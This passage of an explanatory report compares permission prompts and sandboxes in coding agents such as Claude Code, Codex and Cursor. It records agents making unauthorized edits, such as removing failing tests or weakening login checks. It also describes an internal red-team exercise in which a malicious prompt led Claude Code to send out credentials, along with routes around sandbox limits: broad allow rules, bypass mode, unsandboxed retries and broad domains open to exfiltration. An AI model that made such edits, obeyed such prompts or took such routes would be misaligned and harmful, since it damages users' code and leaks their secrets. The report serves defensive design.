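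No test found so far varies only the position or label of "always allow". The nearest evidence is the Conleash study, in which people chose lasting approvals more often than with ordinary prompts. Those approvals were also narrower, so the screen layout may not be the reason. Some users would avoid the option wherever it appeared. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to decide each time.

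Hiding the option could backfire, because users who can't easily save a narrow exception may switch off the prompts. An experiment would therefore have to randomly assign users to different layouts and count both the harmful actions their saved rules cover and the sessions they run in bypass mode.

Users get fewer choices when they refuse a request than when they approve one. Anthropic's sample prompt for Claude Code has four answers, and the only "no" applies just to the current request. A user who never wants the agent to run such a command must write a separate deny rule. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users indicate whether they are refusing one action or the agent's whole approach. A "no, and don't ask again" answer would let users save prohibitions as easily as exceptions, but a prohibition that is too broad would also block harmless work.

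## Asking only at the edge of a sandbox

A better approval screen helps only with prompts that users read, and most prompts are for routine commands. A sandbox removes many of these prompts without anyone having to judge the commands. The operating system limits which files and network addresses the agent can access. The agent can run any command within those limits and asks only when it needs to go beyond them.

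Allow rules and classifiers assess a command before it runs, so they can be wrong about what it will do. A sandbox restricts the running program and every program it starts. As Anthropic points out, these limits apply even if a command does more than its name suggests. In a sandbox without network access, the `npm run analyze` script from the Scale X game could have started but couldn't have sent data to an outside server.

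### One command inside the limits and one at the edge

Suppose a developer works in Claude Code's Manual mode with the sandbox on, and has chosen to approve sandboxed commands automatically. The agent requests `npm test`, and Claude Code runs it in the sandbox without a prompt. The tests can read most files on the computer, but they can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added. If a test tries to change a file elsewhere, the operating system blocks the change. The tests also can't reach outside servers.

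The agent then requests `npm install`, which downloads packages from registry.npmjs.org. Sandboxed commands have no direct connection to the network, so the download request goes to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays connections. The proxy looks for the address in a list of allowed domains, which is empty at first. While the command waits, Claude Code asks the developer whether to allow the address. "Yes" allows it for the rest of the session, and "Yes, and don't ask again" saves a rule for later sessions. Either way, the command stays in the sandbox, and the limits on files still apply.

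Codex uses its sandbox by default, with network access turned off. It asks before editing files outside the project folder or running a command that needs the network. According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex asks to run such an action outside the sandbox. Approval can therefore also lift the limits on files, even if the command only needed to reach one website.

### How many prompts disappear

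Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced Claude Code's sandbox, reported that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Haugland's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (2026) reported that sandboxed agents in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The closest figure for Codex comes from OpenAI's illustrative snapshot, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox.

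| | Published figure | Compared with | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 84% fewer prompts | Use without the sandbox | Number of users, period, method of counting |
| Cursor | 40% fewer stops | Agents without a sandbox | Number of users, differences between the groups |
| Codex | 92.8% of actions inside the sandbox | Nothing | How many would otherwise have needed a prompt |

A user with 100 prompts a day would have 16 left at Anthropic's rate and 60 at Cursor's. The two products may have had different starting points. Claude Code used to ask before most commands, so the sandbox had many prompts to remove. Haugland doesn't say how many of Cursor's unsandboxed agents already had automatic approval, which would have made them stop less often. Only a third of requests on supported systems used Cursor's sandbox, and the users who chose it may have been doing different work.

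The Codex figure doesn't measure a reduction in approval requests, because many of the 9,280 actions might not have needed approval anyway. OpenAI's *Sandbox* credits the sandbox with reducing approval fatigue but gives no figure.

Fewer prompts don't necessarily mean less harm, since bypass mode removes nearly all of them. Let m again be the share of harmful actions that run without a prompt, and r the share of harmful requests that the user refuses. If the sandbox prevents the damage from a share v of the harmful actions that run without a prompt, then:

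**share of harmful actions stopped = m × v + (1 − m) × r**

A user who approves every action by hand stops a share r. The sandbox therefore protects better if v is greater than r, provided the user reads the remaining prompts at least as carefully as before. This means v would have to exceed only 13.6% for Anthropic's testers, but about 60% for the people in Yan's experiment who decided on every action. For an ordinary allow rule, v is zero because nothing limits the command once it runs. None of the three companies has published an estimate of v.

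The remaining prompts may also deserve more attention. Only 720 of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot reached the edge of the sandbox. If every harmful action had to cross it, harmful actions would be about 14 times as common among the prompts as among all actions, which should make them easier to notice. But some harm happens inside the sandbox and never produces a prompt.

### Exceptions for domains, folders and commands

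Users who turn on a sandbox need fewer allow rules for commands, but they start to save exceptions to the sandbox's limits.

The most common exceptions are probably allowed domains, since Haugland reports that Cursor's agents ask to leave the sandbox most often for internet access. Claude Code normally saves an allowed domain for one project, but under some of the settings that administrators use to enforce the sandbox, it saves the domain for all of the developer's projects.

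A saved rule that lets Claude Code's web-reading tool open a documentation site also lets sandboxed commands connect to that site. By default, the sandbox's proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish a command that downloads a manual from one that uploads the user's files.

Auto mode can approve access to a domain without saving it. The agent lists the addresses a command needs, the classifier reviews them together with the command, and the approval ends when the command does. Exceptions therefore don't accumulate, but each decision depends on the classifier.

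A second kind of exception lets a tool write to a folder outside the project, as tools such as npm sometimes do. Anthropic recommends opening the specific folder that a tool needs instead of running the tool outside the sandbox. Such an exception can still be broad. An example from OpenAI's own setup makes `~/development` writable, so Codex could edit every project stored there while working on one.

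Docker, which runs software in containers, doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and most database clients can't connect from inside it. Users can exclude such commands from the sandbox, and the commands then run with the user's full access. An entry for `docker compose *` excludes one group of Docker commands, while `docker *` excludes every Docker command. An excluded command still triggers a permission prompt unless an allow rule also covers it.

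When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude can ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. In Manual mode, the developer gets a prompt unless an allow rule already matches the command. A forgotten `Bash(python:*)` rule would let a Python command that failed in the sandbox rerun outside it without a prompt. Most commands inside the sandbox don't need an allow rule, so developers can delete broad allow rules when they turn the sandbox on. They can also add an ask rule for all retries outside the sandbox, or disable those retries.

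### From one address to the whole internet

Codex can limit network access to a list of domains, whose entries range from a single address to the entire public internet:

| What the user allows | What a command can reach |
|---|---|
| `api.example.com` | That address only |
| `*.example.com` | All subdomains of the site, including any added later |
| `*` | Any public address that no deny rule covers |
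| Network access without the domain filter | Unrestricted outside connections |

The last row is easy to reach because OpenAI has separate settings for network access and the domain filter, and the filter is off by default. A user who turns on network access to fix one failed download therefore allows all other downloads too. OpenAI advises treating `*` as broad network access and using narrower entries where possible.

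Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak out of the sandbox. Anyone can open a GitHub account, so you can't tell from the domain alone who will receive an upload. OpenAI's *Permissions* similarly notes that domain rules don't determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy.

Anthropic had this problem in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. The sandbox had to allow connections to Anthropic's own service because the product can't work without it, according to *How we contain Claude across products*. Someone outside the company reported that files could end up in a stranger's account on that service. Anthropic then added a check that requests carry the session's own credentials. It now describes an allowed domain as a "capability grant", meaning that the user permits everything the service at that address can do. Website operators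 made much the same mistake when they trusted a whole host to allow one script.

The number of allowed domains is a poor measure of exposure, because a single domain where anyone can receive files may be riskier than many subdomains that the user's company controls.

### What the limits can't judge

A sandbox treats all changes to a writable file alike. An agent could delete a day's unsaved work, remove a failing test or weaken a login check through ordinary edits within the project folder. Many of the unauthorized changes in Ji and colleagues' test of auto mode were edits of this kind, and a sandbox that made the same folder writable would have allowed them too.

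An edit can also cause harm later. OpenAI warns that other tools or people may run an edited script or build step outside the sandbox. Codex therefore keeps its own settings and the project's version-control data read-only, even within writable folders, and Claude Code does the same for files such as its settings and shell startup scripts. Neither can protect source code this way, because the agent's job is to change it, so users still have to review those changes.

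Claude Code's sandbox also limits reading much less than writing. By default, commands can read nearly the whole computer, including files that contain passwords. Users can block particular files, but Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect. The network limits are therefore the main protection against secrets leaving the machine, and each allowed domain loosens those limits.

Many tool calls also bypass these limits because they aren't shell commands. Claude Code's own file tools and its connections to outside services run outside the sandbox, and Codex has separate controls for connected services. In the invoice example, an agent that emailed report.csv to the auditor through a connected service wouldn't have reached the sandbox's edge.

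A sandbox doesn't depend on inferring what the user wants, which helps when the user's instructions are harmful. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Claude followed it and sent out credentials in 24 of 25 repeats. Because the instructions came from the user, a classifier that checks for the user's intent would have been unlikely to block them. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access would have stopped the attack.

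### Setup, broken tools and the off switch

The case against sandboxes is mostly practical. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. It needs no installation on a Mac, but Linux users have to install two packages, and it doesn't run directly on Windows. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. An older version of Anthropic's documentation, *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, says Claude Code shows a warning then. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agents with AI Workbench* cautions that sandboxes differ between agents, operating systems and containers, and that some may silently switch to weaker protection. Users could then rely on protection they don't have.

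Better defaults would answer part of this objection. Codex turns its sandbox on automatically, and the code editor company Zed has done the same for its agent's terminal. The consultancy Thoughtworks calls sandboxing "a sensible default" in *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (2026). Administrators can also make Claude Code refuse to start without its sandbox. This prevents it from switching to unprotected commands, but work stops until someone fixes the installation.

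It is harder to keep a sandbox from breaking tools. Haugland writes that even basic tests and builds can need unexpected privileges, so a simple sandbox would interrupt ordinary work. Cursor's agents initially kept retrying blocked commands without requesting more access. The company added the restriction responsible to the error messages and reports that agents then recovered much better, though it gives no figures. Some failures can be fixed without an exception. For example, the test program Jest can hang in Claude Code's sandbox but works with one option changed.

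Frustrated users may also bypass the limits. In one settings file at OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a rule always allowing a command that starts another copy of Codex without a sandbox or prompts. In Claude Code, bypass mode weakens the sandbox even if the sandbox stays on. Unless the user or an administrator has locked the list of domains, commands can connect to any address that isn't explicitly denied, and retries outside the sandbox normally run without a prompt.

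OpenAI addresses the frustration by having a second model do the review at the edge of the sandbox. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* instead presents the sandbox as an alternative to more detailed command rules, explaining that the company chose not to build an extremely granular allowlist. A sandbox could need less upkeep in the long run, because a project usually needs the same few folders and addresses while an agent keeps writing new commands.

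The time saved can also be worth the setup. People took roughly eight seconds per prompt in Yan's experiment. At that rate, a user with 100 prompts a day would save about 11 minutes a day with an 84% reduction and five minutes with a 40% reduction, and would recover an hour of setup in about five or 11 working days. Each broken tool would add to that time, and a user who approves prompts in a second or two would save far less.

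None of the three companies reports how often users widen the limits or how many stop using the sandbox after a tool fails. The closest figure is that a third of requests ran in Cursor's sandbox, but this doesn't separate users who never tried the sandbox from those who switched it off.
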